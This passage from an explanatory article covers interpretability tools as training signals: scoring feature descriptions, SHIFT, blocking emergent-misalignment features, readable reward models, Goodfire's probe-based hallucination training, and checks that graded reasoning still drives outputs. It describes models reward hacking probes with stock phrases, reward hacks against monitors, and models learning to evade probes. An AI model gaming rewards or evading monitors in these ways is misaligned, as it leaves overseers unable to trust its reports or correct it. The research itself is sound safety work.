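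$$S = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

Suppose a feature responds to all cats, but its description is "kittens". Every prompt about kittens activates it, so $A = 1$. If three quarters of the near misses are about adult cats, those prompts activate it too, so $B = 0.25$ and the score is only 0.4. A description that is too broad, such as "animals", lowers $A$ instead.

The paper introduces DAFI, an AI agent that describes features, then repeatedly tests and revises its descriptions. Its descriptions of what activated 100 features scored 91.4%. Describing how the same features affected the model's output was harder, and those descriptions scored 66.7%. The second score rises when a description covers tokens that the feature promotes and falls when it covers tokens that the feature suppresses. Both scores may be somewhat too high, because DAFI uses the same kinds of score as feedback when it revises.

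A feature can respond to one kind of text and make a very different kind more likely. In the paper's example, a feature responds to words about cats but makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Among features with reliable descriptions of both what activates them and what they do, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%. A person who saw only the passages that activate the cat feature might remove it to stop a model from mentioning cats, and mainly reduce the model's use of affectionate adjectives instead. Ratings based only on activating passages are therefore a poor basis for deciding which features to remove.

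Two researchers experienced with sparse autoencoders checked 40 of DAFI's explanations of how a feature's inputs and effects were connected, without seeing the automatic scores or each other's ratings. One researcher's pass-or-fail judgements matched the automatic ones for 95.0% of features and the other's for 92.5%, so the two agreed with each other on at least 87.5%. This supports the automatic score, but the sample was small and both raters were specialists.

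### Readable features in untrained networks

A feature can also be readable without reflecting anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters. In many settings, the features' automatic readability scores were similar to those of features from trained models.

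A likely reason is that an untrained network still produces different activations for different words. An autoencoder could therefore find a feature for "round" in a network that has never learned anything about shapes. A description of that feature would be correct, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned.

This result is a weaker objection to human ratings than to automatic ones, because Heap and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the features. Automatic scores are also still somewhat informative. *Jumping Ahead* left the language model unchanged but randomized the autoencoder. Descriptions of the resulting features predicted their activity much less well than with a trained autoencoder, though still better than chance.

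Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing a model's features with those from a randomised model, and measuring how abstract the features are. A feature that responds to sarcasm in many wordings is more likely to reflect learning than one that responds to a single word. A developer who wants to change a model's behaviour can also measure how much a feature influences that behaviour. The best-known test of usefulness begins with this measurement.

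### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Marks and colleagues call their method SHIFT, for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. They tested it on a classifier that had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every answer right by recognising gender.

The method works as follows:

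1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's success on the training data.
2. Have a person inspect each one and decide whether it is relevant to the job.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data without those features.

To measure the influence of a feature $a$ on an input $x$, the researchers use

$$\text{effect} = m(x \text{ with } a = 0) - m(x)$$

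where $m$ is the classifier's loss, which is higher when it gives the right answer a lower probability. If setting a feature to zero raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.7, the effect is 0.5. Testing every feature this way would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from derivatives.

This left 67 features. The researchers looked at the text that activated each one and its effect on the model's output, and judged 55 of them irrelevant. One of the 55 responded to words about women in biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept a feature that responded to "nurse" and "RN".

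They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, treating "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". An unbiased classifier would score about 50%. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
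| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features eliminated most of the bias, and after retraining, the classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data. The judges used extra text to interpret the features, but no extra labelled biographies. A classifier restricted to 20 concepts the researchers named in advance, such as "hospital" and "tenure", reached only 83.3% accuracy.

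The human judgements also worked about as well as selecting features with the balanced data, which the judges didn't have. When the researchers used that data to pick the 55 features that contributed most to recognising gender, profession accuracy was again 88.5%, but accuracy for the worst group was lower than with the human judgements, at 62.9%. Picking neurons the same way gave a profession accuracy of 75.5%. The researchers gave up on having people choose neurons, because almost none were readable.

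SHIFT is good evidence that some learned features are worth acting on, but the test was favourable. The model was very small and had to choose between only two professions, and the shortcut involved easily recognised words. The researchers also made the judgements themselves, knowing that they had built the training data around gender.

It is also hard to tell how much the results depended on careful judgement. The researchers removed 55 of the features they inspected (82%), and a random choice of 55 would on average have included 45 of the same ones. It would help to compare their choice with random removal and to have several people choose independently.

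### Finding a shortcut nobody has mentioned

Developers most need this kind of inspection when they don't know what is wrong. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, could detect faults in image classifiers. They decided whether to recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. Some classifiers were sound, and others relied on a shortcut, such as a tag, that the researchers had added to the training images. The researchers told only half of the participant groups in advance about possible shortcuts.

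Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds. SmoothGrad highlights the parts of an image that affect the prediction. TCAV measures how much the prediction depends on concepts that someone has named. Influence functions list the training images that most affected the prediction. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
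|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated it a point lower than the sound model, so the explanations seem to have raised some doubts. But a median rating of 3 is neutral, and a hospital given a neutral verdict on a faulty model might still use it. Even with a warning, only the people using TCAV rejected the faulty model.

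The researchers' other tests suggest why. TCAV can only test concepts that people have thought of, and its results for ordinary concepts were similar in sound and faulty models. Methods that highlight parts of an image also often highlighted a tag even when the model wasn't using it. None of the methods dealt reliably with a blurred background, which is hard to see.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It offers a way to score how well different kinds of explanation do this. A good score would show that the explanation contains the necessary information, but a person would still have to notice it.

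Sparse autoencoders don't have TCAV's main limitation, because nobody has to name a concept before the autoencoder can find it. In SHIFT, a person reading the list of 67 features would have come across "husband" and "née" without having thought about gender beforehand. They would also know that each feature on the list had a measurable effect on the classifier.

This makes it plausible that people could find unknown shortcuts by reading features, but the SHIFT experiment didn't test this, because the judges knew about the shortcut. The obvious next step is to repeat the experiment with judges who know only what the classifier is for, and to include some classifiers with nothing wrong with them. The new experiment should also use shortcuts less conspicuous than pronouns, such as a slight difference in writing style between two sources of biographies.

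### The cost of describing features

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. That is around $3.60 per unit to measure how readable each one is, without producing a description of it. At that price, testing a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost about $58,000, and testing one of 131,072, the size used in *Jumping Ahead*, would cost about $470,000. A developer might want a dictionary for every layer of a model, which would multiply the cost.

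Liu and colleagues report how many tokens several automatic methods use per feature. The table converts these counts into dollars, assuming a price of $1 per million tokens. Token Change describes only a feature's effect on the output, and SAGE describes only what activates it. DAFI and Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, describe both and explain how the two are connected.

| Method | Tokens per feature | Cost per feature | Cost for 16,384 features |
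|---|---|---|---|
| Token Change | 4,840 | $0.005 | $79 |
| DAFI | 758,000 | $0.76 | $12,400 |
| SAGE | 796,000 | $0.80 | $13,000 |
| Claude Code, no budget limit | 13.3 million | $13.30 | $218,000 |

Automatic description isn't always cheap. The cheapest method costs almost nothing, but its descriptions of effects on the output scored 27.8%, compared with 66.7% for DAFI's. Claude Code without a budget limit used about 18 times as many tokens as DAFI, and would cost more per feature than the human test of readability.

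Much of the usual computation goes into searching a large collection of text for activating passages, which is efficient for a whole dictionary of features but wasteful for a few. DAFI can instead put each word in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the word. Descriptions that started from this evidence scored 88.5% after revision, slightly below the 91.4% for those that started from a text search.

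The largest saving comes from not describing most features. Marks and colleagues trained 19 dictionaries on Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features, for a total of more than 620,000. They had to examine only 67. If an expert on $60 an hour spent five minutes on each, the work would take less than six hours and cost $335. At that price, a developer could afford to have several people judge each of these features, using weak examples and near misses as well as the strongest examples.

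This saving depends on the task being narrow. A classifier makes one kind of decision, and a program can rank features by their influence on it. A general-purpose assistant makes many kinds, so a developer would first have to choose which to examine, and could easily miss the one with the problem.

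## Turning judgements about internal features into a training signal

SHIFT removed unwanted features from a classifier that had already learned to use them. Developers can also use judgements about features to shape a model while it trains, and there are three main ways to do this:

| Method | What it does | Where a person's judgement can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Block features | Stops fine-tuning from using or strengthening certain features | Deciding which features are unwanted |
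| Build a readable reward model | Scores a response by adding up its features, each with a weight | Choosing between responses, or changing a feature's weight |
| Reward outputs with a probe | Rewards text in which a probe detects a desired property | Labelling the examples that train the probe |

In most experiments so far, software has made these judgements instead of people.

### Blocking unwanted features during fine-tuning

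Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves elsewhere. For example, a model trained to give bad financial advice may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Suppose $d$ is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept. Whenever the model processes training text, the program replaces the activation pattern $h$ with

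$$h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and $d$ is (1, 0), removing the component of $h$ along $d$ leaves (0, 4). Because the concept represented by $d$ is never available, fine-tuning can't teach the model to rely on it. A person can choose which directions to remove by reading the text that activates them.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a test of this kind of removal. Removing a few directions linked to misalignment prevented it, while removing the same number of random directions left misalignment at 27.5%.

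Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, leave the features in place but penalise the model for strengthening them. They chose the features in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a model on bad financial advice and found the sparse autoencoder features whose activity changed most.
2. They pushed each feature in the same direction in the original model, to see whether this caused misalignment, and in the opposite direction in the misaligned model, to see whether this repaired it.
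3. They kept the 20 features with the strongest effects that didn't make the text incoherent.

They then fine-tuned the original model again. For features that become more active with misalignment, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_k \max\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{orig}},\ 0\big)^2$$

where $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ and $z_k^{\text{orig}}$ is its activity in the original model on the same text. If a feature rises from 1 to 3, the penalty is 4, and if it falls to 0.5, there is no penalty. For features that become less active with misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

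The researchers chose the features by their measured effects, so nobody had to interpret them. This avoids the problem that a description can fit what activates a feature but not what the feature does. Language models judged which answers were misaligned, so people contributed their judgement mainly through the written instructions for those models.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to the test questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty cut this to 21%. A very strong one cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Penalising features found with the financial advice also reduced misalignment from other harmful training data. Across six such datasets, one setting reduced misalignment by 93% on average and made only 2.7% more answers incoherent. Penalising random features didn't help.

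The effect faded with longer training. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the model again, they found new features in the same layer that could control misalignment, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower. A list of unwanted features can therefore go out of date while the model trains, even if every judgement behind it was right.

### A reward model made of readable features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM. Its score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a weighted sum of feature activities:

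$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

The features come from a sparse autoencoder in the middle of a language model. SARM learns its weights as an ordinary reward model does, from choices between pairs of responses (about 80,000 of them), so raters don't have to label features. GPT-4o named the features after training, based on the text that activated them.

A person who disagrees with what the model rewards can change a weight directly. Suppose a feature for polite endings has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.4, so it adds 1.2 to the score. Setting the weight to 0 removes those 1.2 points and doesn't affect the scores of responses where the feature is inactive.

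The researchers tried this with the feature most strongly associated with safe responses. Multiplying its weight by a constant raised the scores of good responses to safety-related prompts and barely changed the other scores. They didn't train a language model on the edited reward, so the test doesn't show how the edit would affect a model's behaviour.

Making the reward readable didn't seem to reduce accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

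The feature names are less reliable than the arithmetic. One feature that GPT-4o described as being about ethical considerations also responds to the phrase "feel free to ask". Raising its weight to get more ethical answers might just produce more polite endings.

A person checking a score would also have many features to review. The largest SARM uses up to 192 for each score, out of a dictionary of 65,536. An expert who spent five minutes on each of 192 features would need 16 hours to check one score, so in practice a person would look only at the features that contribute most.

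### Reinforcement learning from feature rewards

The most developed example of a probe used as a reward is reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), which Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire published in *Features as Rewards* (February 2026). They used it to reduce how often Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT hallucinates, or presents false claims as fact.

The method assumes that the model's activations contain information about whether a claim is true, and that the model doesn't fully use this information when it writes. Goodfire's blog post about the work, *Features as Rewards*, suggests that a model may be unsure whether the user wants facts, because language models also write fiction. It also suggests that earlier training may have rewarded confident answers because checking them was too expensive.

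Training works as follows:

1. Gemma writes a long answer to a factual question.
2. A probe reads the activations at each token and locates the separate claims, such as a name or a date.
3. Another probe estimates the probability that each claim is false, and flags those at 0.7 or above.
4. In a separate prompt, Gemma decides whether to maintain, retract or correct a flagged claim, and writes a short passage that does so.
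5. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the passage. A probe on the copy's activations predicts whether the correction or retraction succeeded, with a different probe for each.
6. Gemma trains with reinforcement learning on rewards based on these predictions.

The original Gemma also checks whether each passage is readable and specific. If $p$ is the probability of success that the probe predicts, the rewards are:

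| Passage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable or badly formatted | −0.2 |
| Maintains the claim, or is too vague | 0 |
| Corrects the claim | $p$, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95 |
| Retracts the claim | 0.65 × ($p - \mu$), with $p - \mu$ limited to the same range |

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so it gets a smaller reward. $\mu$ starts at 0 and rises when more than 40% of the passages are retractions. As $\mu$ rises from 0 to 0.2, the reward for a retraction with $p = 0.9$ falls from 0.59 to 0.46. By then, a correction with $p = 0.5$ gets a larger reward than that retraction.

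### How much the training helped

When run with the probes, the trained Gemma was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. The table breaks this down, with results averaged over three training runs. Where the model inserted corrections and retractions, the probes picked each one from 32 candidates.

| Setup | False claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
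| Trained Gemma alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained Gemma, with corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, after allowing for the claims it corrected or retracted | 7.4 | 58% |

Most of the improvement therefore depends on keeping the probes running after training. Inserting corrections strongly affects the rest of the answer, probably because the model stops building on earlier mistakes and becomes more careful.

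Even without this training, Gemma made about 31% fewer false claims with the same probes and inserted corrections. Training raised the reduction to about 57%, and choosing the best of 32 passages added roughly one more percentage point. Training Gemma to imitate labelled corrections and retractions, without reinforcement learning, reduced false claims by 39% in a single run.

The trained model still made about 63 claims per answer on its own, so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less. Its scores on standard tests hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

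The reward is flawed because maintaining a claim earns nothing, even if the claim is true. The probes mistakenly flagged only about one true claim per answer. Gemma maintained 29% to 44% of these claims before training and almost none afterwards.

In about 3% of answers, inserted passages disrupted the rest of the text. In one answer about a real Supreme Court case, the model wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting its statements.

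### What human labels would change

The labels that trained the probes came from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, not from people. Gemini checked about 5 million claims and graded about 659,000 corrections and retractions. People chose the goal, wrote the instructions and checked over 500 of the examples by hand.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064, while the probes cost $3,818. That makes the probes about 90 times cheaper, at 0.04 cents per rewarded passage instead of 3.5 cents. But this leaves out the cost of labelling the 659,000 passages used to train the reward probes. At 3.5 cents each, the labels would have cost about $23,000, which makes the probes about 13 times cheaper for a single training run. Developers can reuse the probes, so the saving grows with further runs.

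Human labelling would cost far more than the training. If a person took five minutes to check each passage and earned $15 an hour, 659,000 labels would take 55,000 hours and cost $824,000. Checking the 5 million claims at the same speed would cost another $6.2 million.

A developer who wanted human labels would therefore have to use far fewer. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward probe fitted on 3,766 labels, each for one criterion in a grading rubric. Those labels cost about $2.43 in total. The same number of human labels would cost about $4,700 at the rate above, which is affordable, but fact-checking may need many more labels than a rubric does because it covers so many subjects.

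Human labels would be especially useful for testing. Gemini graded both the training data and the final results, so if it consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the mistake affects both the model and the measured improvement. People could check a random sample instead. Confirming the smallest part of the result, the 10% reduction from the trained model alone, would take roughly 4,200 claims from each model, or about 700 hours and $10,500. A much smaller sample would be enough to confirm most of the 58% reduction.

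### When a good predictor makes a bad reward

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a very small model on Countdown puzzles, which involve combining a few numbers to reach a target, using each number once. A linear probe on the model's activations could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.98).

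Using the probe to pick the best of 16 finished solutions raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. But when the probe's score was the only reward, accuracy fell from 55% to 24%. In another run, which started from a less trained model, it fell from 29% to 7%. In both runs the average probe score rose to 0.99.

The model had learned to write text that looked like a good solution. The original model had used phrases such as "step by step" somewhat more often when its answer was right, and the probe had apparently learned this correlation. Before training on the probe, 15% of solutions contained at least three of seven stock patterns. In the second run, all solutions eventually did, including those with wrong arithmetic. For example, when asked to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46, the model said it would analyse the problem step by step and then used 97 twice.

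An AUC measures how well a probe judges the outputs a model produces now. Reinforcement learning changes those outputs, and it favours whatever the probe scores highest, including rare mistakes that hardly affect the AUC. Suppose a model's solutions fall into three groups:

| Solutions | Share before training | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 0.90 |
| Wrong but convincing | 1% | 0.99 |
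| Other wrong solutions | 39% | 0.10 |

This probe ranks a random correct solution above a random wrong one 97.5% of the time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. If the penalty has weight $\beta$ and $f(y)$ is the probe's score for output $y$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{f(y)/\beta}$$

A smaller $\beta$ lets training pursue the score harder, with these results:

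| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Correct | Wrong but convincing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 4% |
| 0.02 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 99% |

The same probe can therefore make the model much better or ruin it, depending on how strongly training optimizes the score. Selecting solutions by score is usually a weaker form of optimization. In this example, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions gives 85% accuracy, because most sets of 16 contain no convincing mistake. Choosing the highest-scoring of 256 would give only 8%.

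A robot experiment suggests that readable features can fail in a similar way. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 study of a simulated robot, used sparse autoencoder features that were related to the task and seemed to be associated with success. Choosing the candidate movements with the highest feature reward raised that reward well above the level from random choices, but the robot succeeded in one of four attempts, the same as with random choices. A sampler without the feature reward succeeded in three, and the robot's ordinary controller succeeded in all four. Four attempts are too few to measure the difference in success rates, and the study involved no training.

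A weak predictor can also make a useful reward. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programming puzzles for another model to practise on. A puzzle counted as useful if the other model solved it in one to three of eight attempts. Their probe predicted this with about 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Yet when they trained the puzzle-writing model on the probe's score, the share of useful puzzles rose from 10% to 20%, which they measured with real attempts rather than the probe.

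They also found that accuracy alone was a poor guide to which probes would work. The spread of a probe's scores tracked the improvement more closely. A probe that gives nearly the same score to everything the model writes provides almost nothing to learn from, however well it does on a test set.

### Choosing how to use a probe

The three training experiments differ in several ways at once, so it isn't possible to say which difference prevented a collapse.

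| | Hallucinations | Programming puzzles | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model the probe reads | Frozen original | Frozen original | Copy of the latest model, reloaded each round |
| Reward probe | Small attention network | Small network | Linear |
| Other parts of the reward | Readability and specificity | Check that the puzzle is valid | None |
| Penalty weight | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Training steps | 360 | 30 | 100 |
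| Result | Fewer false claims | More useful puzzles, less variety | Accuracy collapsed |

The length of training may matter a lot. In the Countdown run that began at 55%, accuracy held up fairly well for the first 30 steps and then fell steeply. The puzzle experiment might also have had problems if it had continued. The share of puzzles about sorting and order had already risen from 32% to 74%, which was a warning sign. In a related mathematics experiment, a penalty weight of 0.02 led to complete collapse.

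**Frozen or updated model.** If the probe reads activations from the model being trained, the model can raise its score by changing those activations without improving its text. With a frozen copy, the reward depends only on the text. This is a good reason to use a frozen copy, but the model can still write text that fools the probe. The stock phrases in the Countdown experiment might well have done so even with a frozen copy.

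Researchers disagree about whether to train on internal features, partly because doing so could ruin probes as a way of monitoring models. After RLFR, the reward probes worked as well on the trained Gemma as on the original. This is encouraging, but the two models still made very similar predictions, so it wasn't a hard test. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a probe worked almost equally well before and after reinforcement learning. However, the models' activations had hardly changed, and the paper warns that such models can't show whether a probe would still work after a larger change.

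**Simple or expressive probe.** Prasad and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a small probe on existing features has fewer ways to go wrong than a full reward model. A simple probe also needs fewer labels, which matters if people supply them. But the simplest probe in the table is the one that failed. A linear probe can still learn to associate a certain style with right answers if the two always appear together in its training examples.

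Using several probes may help more. Wolf and colleagues trained two and rewarded each puzzle according to the lower score, so a puzzle had to score well on both. For one of the models they wrote puzzles for, this cut the share of puzzles on the most common topic from 67% to 54%, but the share of useful puzzles also fell, from 12.6% to 9.8%.

**Probe alone or with outcomes.** Where a program can check the answer, its verdict should limit the reward the probe can give. Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the checker's, which was 1 for a right answer and at most 0.1 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer with a perfect probe score earned at most 0.1. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was 61%, compared with 58% for the checker alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Using the probe only to pick which solutions the model learned from, while the checker supplied the reward,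 was also safe and gave 60% accuracy.

Where no program can check the answer, people could fill part of this role. They can't grade every output, but they could regularly grade the ones that the probe scores highest, much as OpenAI's raters labelled the most convincing wrong solutions for PRM800K. The developer could then retrain the probe on the mistakes they find, or stop training when such mistakes become common. Wolf and colleagues tested the retraining in a small experiment, using automatic labels instead of human ones. Retraining kept most of the improvement without the puzzles all ending up on one topic.

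## Checking that the graded intermediate still drives the output

Retraining a probe on its mistakes can keep the reward accurate, but it doesn't show whether the intermediate still affects the output. Because training rewards an intermediate for looking right, a model can earn the reward either by working better or by producing a better-looking intermediate while something else determines the output. In the fraction problem, step labels might teach a model to write "3x − 7" every time without changing how it arrives at 14. In a concept bottleneck, a unit that matches people's labels can still leak other information to the output.

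Experiments have found this problem in reasoning traces, and OpenAI warned in March 2025 that strong direct supervision can make a trace misleading. Rereading the trace won't reveal the problem, because looking right is what training rewarded. A developer has to compare the intermediate with something else:

| Check | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change or delete a step and let the model continue | The answer changes to match, or the model points out the error | The model gives its old answer without comment |
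| Set a concept or feature by hand | The output changes as the concept's meaning implies | The output hardly changes, or changes in an unrelated way |
| Keep a second reader that training never uses | Both readers report similar improvement | Only the reader that supplied the reward reports improvement |
| Have people grade fresh samples after training | People approve about as many as the reward model predicts | People approve far fewer |
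| Plot intermediate scores against outcomes | Both rise | Scores rise while outcomes stall or fall |

Developers should run these checks both before and after training. Traces are only partly faithful even without grading, so a poor result after training may not be caused by the training.

### Changing a step

Suppose a developer takes a correct solution to the fraction problem, changes "3x − 7" to "3x − 9", deletes everything after that line and has the model write the rest. If the model uses the altered line, it should answer 18, because 18/45 is 2/5. If it instead points out that the problem gives 7 and answers 14, it also passes, because it evidently took the line into account. An answer of 14 with no mention of the error is worrying, because it suggests the model didn't use the line.

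The following numbers are invented. The developer alters 200 solutions to similar problems before training on step labels, and another 200 afterwards:

| What the model does | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer that the altered line implies | 56% | 20% |
| Points out the error and gives the original answer | 30% | 32% |
| Gives the original answer without comment | 14% | 48% |

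Over the same period, the share of ordinary steps that raters approve rises from 70% to 95%, so the training would look successful from the ratings alone. But the model now ignores the altered line about half the time, an increase of 34 points, with a margin of error of about 8.

The model may ignore altered lines simply because it has become so good at these problems that it no longer needs to write anything down. To rule this out, the developer should repeat the test on problems that the model gets wrong when it has to answer immediately. If it still ignores the altered lines and answers correctly, its answer probably doesn't depend on the written steps in the way it appears to.

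Deleting a step is a weaker test than altering one, because the model can often reconstruct the missing step from the problem. Deletion also shortens the text, and length alone can affect the output. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model benefits slightly from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of its reasoning. A fairer comparison would replace the deleted step with filler of the same length.

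A developer can also reword a trace without changing its meaning, and the answer should stay the same. When Anthropic paraphrased Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems, the model did just as well, so its accuracy didn't depend on a private use of particular words. A model whose answers didn't depend on its reasoning at all would also pass this test, but Mythos Preview can solve much longer mathematics problems with reasoning than without it. Together, the two results suggest that the readable content was helping, at least in mathematics.

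### Setting a concept or feature

For a concept bottleneck, an expert can correct a concept and see whether the output gets closer to the truth. A change in the output isn't enough, because in the arthritis example, setting "bone spur" to 0 lowers the estimated risk by simple arithmetic, whatever that unit encodes. One of Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks, trained with a very low weight on the concept labels, failed this test because replacing its concept values with the correct ones made its predictions slightly worse.

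Features inside an ordinary network are harder to test because the network may hold the same information in several places, so setting a feature to zero might change nothing even though the property matters. It helps to also activate the feature on inputs where it is normally absent. The developer should also change random features by the same amount for comparison, since any large enough disturbance will affect the output.

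Developers should repeat these tests during training and search for new features each time, because a list of features can go out of date, as it did in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment.

### Keeping a second reader

The second reader can be a probe, a language model or a group of people, as long as training never uses its judgments. It should also differ from the first reader, for example in its training labels or underlying model. Two probes trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

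Anthropic describes a version of this for alignment problems in general. It keeps three things separate:

1. Monitoring and audits look for problems, and the company doesn't train on their verdicts.
2. When they find one, staff build a simple test that recreates it, and use this test to compare possible fixes.
3. The training data for the fix comes from a third set of situations, unlike those in the test or the audits.

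The separation isn't complete, because the company still acts on what its monitors find, which influences training indirectly. The company acknowledges that repeatedly adjusting a model until an evaluation improves could have much the same effect as training on the evaluation.

A second reader also needs testing on known failures. Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, and it reliably caught about 90% of them. One it didn't reliably catch was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grading model accepted it. This kind of failure makes a second reader less useful because the reader and the grader miss the same mistake.

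### Grading fresh samples and tracking outcomes

Because training changes a model's outputs, people should grade new samples afterwards, without knowing which version of the model wrote them. If the reward model predicts that people will approve 90% of steps and they approve only 60%, its scores are no longer reliable. With 200 independently sampled steps, the margin of error is about 7 points, which is small enough to detect a gap that large.

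This check tests only whether the intermediate is still right. In the invented example, the trained model would easily pass with 95% approval, and we would find the problem only by altering lines. People can also grade the altered solutions, since somebody has to decide whether the model acknowledged the error.

Where a program can verify answers, the easiest check is to compare scores with outcomes, which developers can do throughout training. Yeung and Ramaswamy's Countdown experiment shows a clear failure, in which the probe's scores rose while accuracy collapsed. A developer who saw this happening could stop training and return to an earlier version of the model. But the check can miss a failure, because scores and accuracy can both rise while the model learns to reach its answers another way. This is another reason to alter steps as well.

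When a task's results take years, there is no outcome to plot. People's grades on fresh samples have to take its place, and they are much slower to collect.

### Does training on a tool wear it out?

Interpretability tools, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, are natural candidates for a second way to check whether the graded intermediate still drives the output. Researchers disagree about whether they can still provide that check if developers also use such tools in training.

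*The Most Forbidden Technique*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the critics' rule that developers should train on final outputs and never on the tool they use to detect misbehavior. Training against the tool teaches the model to defeat it, so developers can no longer see what the model is doing when they most need to. Mowshowitz's main example is the reasoning trace, but critics apply the same rule to a model's internal features.

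Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) accepts part of the criticism but replies that the effect depends on how the signal enters training. If training adjusts a model's activations directly to lower a probe's score, the model learns to evade the probe while keeping the unwanted behaviour. Removing an unwanted direction from each training update also fails, because the model eventually learns another way to represent the same concept.

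Goodfire's principle is to avoid pushing against what a model would otherwise learn from its training data. In its example, a text shows a model doing arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. Goodfire uses sparse autoencoder features to list what a model would learn from the text, and wants developers to be able to keep the arithmetic and leave out the pirate talk. It names several methods that inspired this approach, including concept ablation fine-tuning, but gives no results for the pirate example.

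One objection is that developers can choose only among features they have found and interpreted correctly, so the rest of the network may learn the unwanted lesson instead. This is a serious concern with current tools because sparse autoencoders miss part of what a model's activations contain.

Critics can also point to the experiments on reasoning traces, the new features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu found after longer training, and the failure of the Countdown probe. None of these results came from Goodfire's setup, in which the probe reads a frozen copy of the original model.

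Goodfire's best evidence is that the probes from its hallucination experiment still worked on the trained model, although this was a fairly easy test. Prasad and colleagues conclude that training changed the model's behaviour more easily than its representations, but call the result "only a first data point". Goodfire mentions similar findings elsewhere without giving figures, and its business depends on such methods working.

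Once a probe has supplied the reward, it is no longer an independent check, even if it keeps working. Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders. A final test happens only once, so it can use slower tools, such as AI agents that investigate the model at length. The company acknowledges that this is still hypothetical. It also notes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent information, so whatever defeats one might defeat several.

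An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same task for the same length of time, and change only how the probe's signal enters:

- Training adjusts the activations directly to improve the probe's score.
- The score is a reward, and the probe reads the model in training.
- The score is a reward, and the probe reads a frozen copy.
- Training doesn't use the probe.

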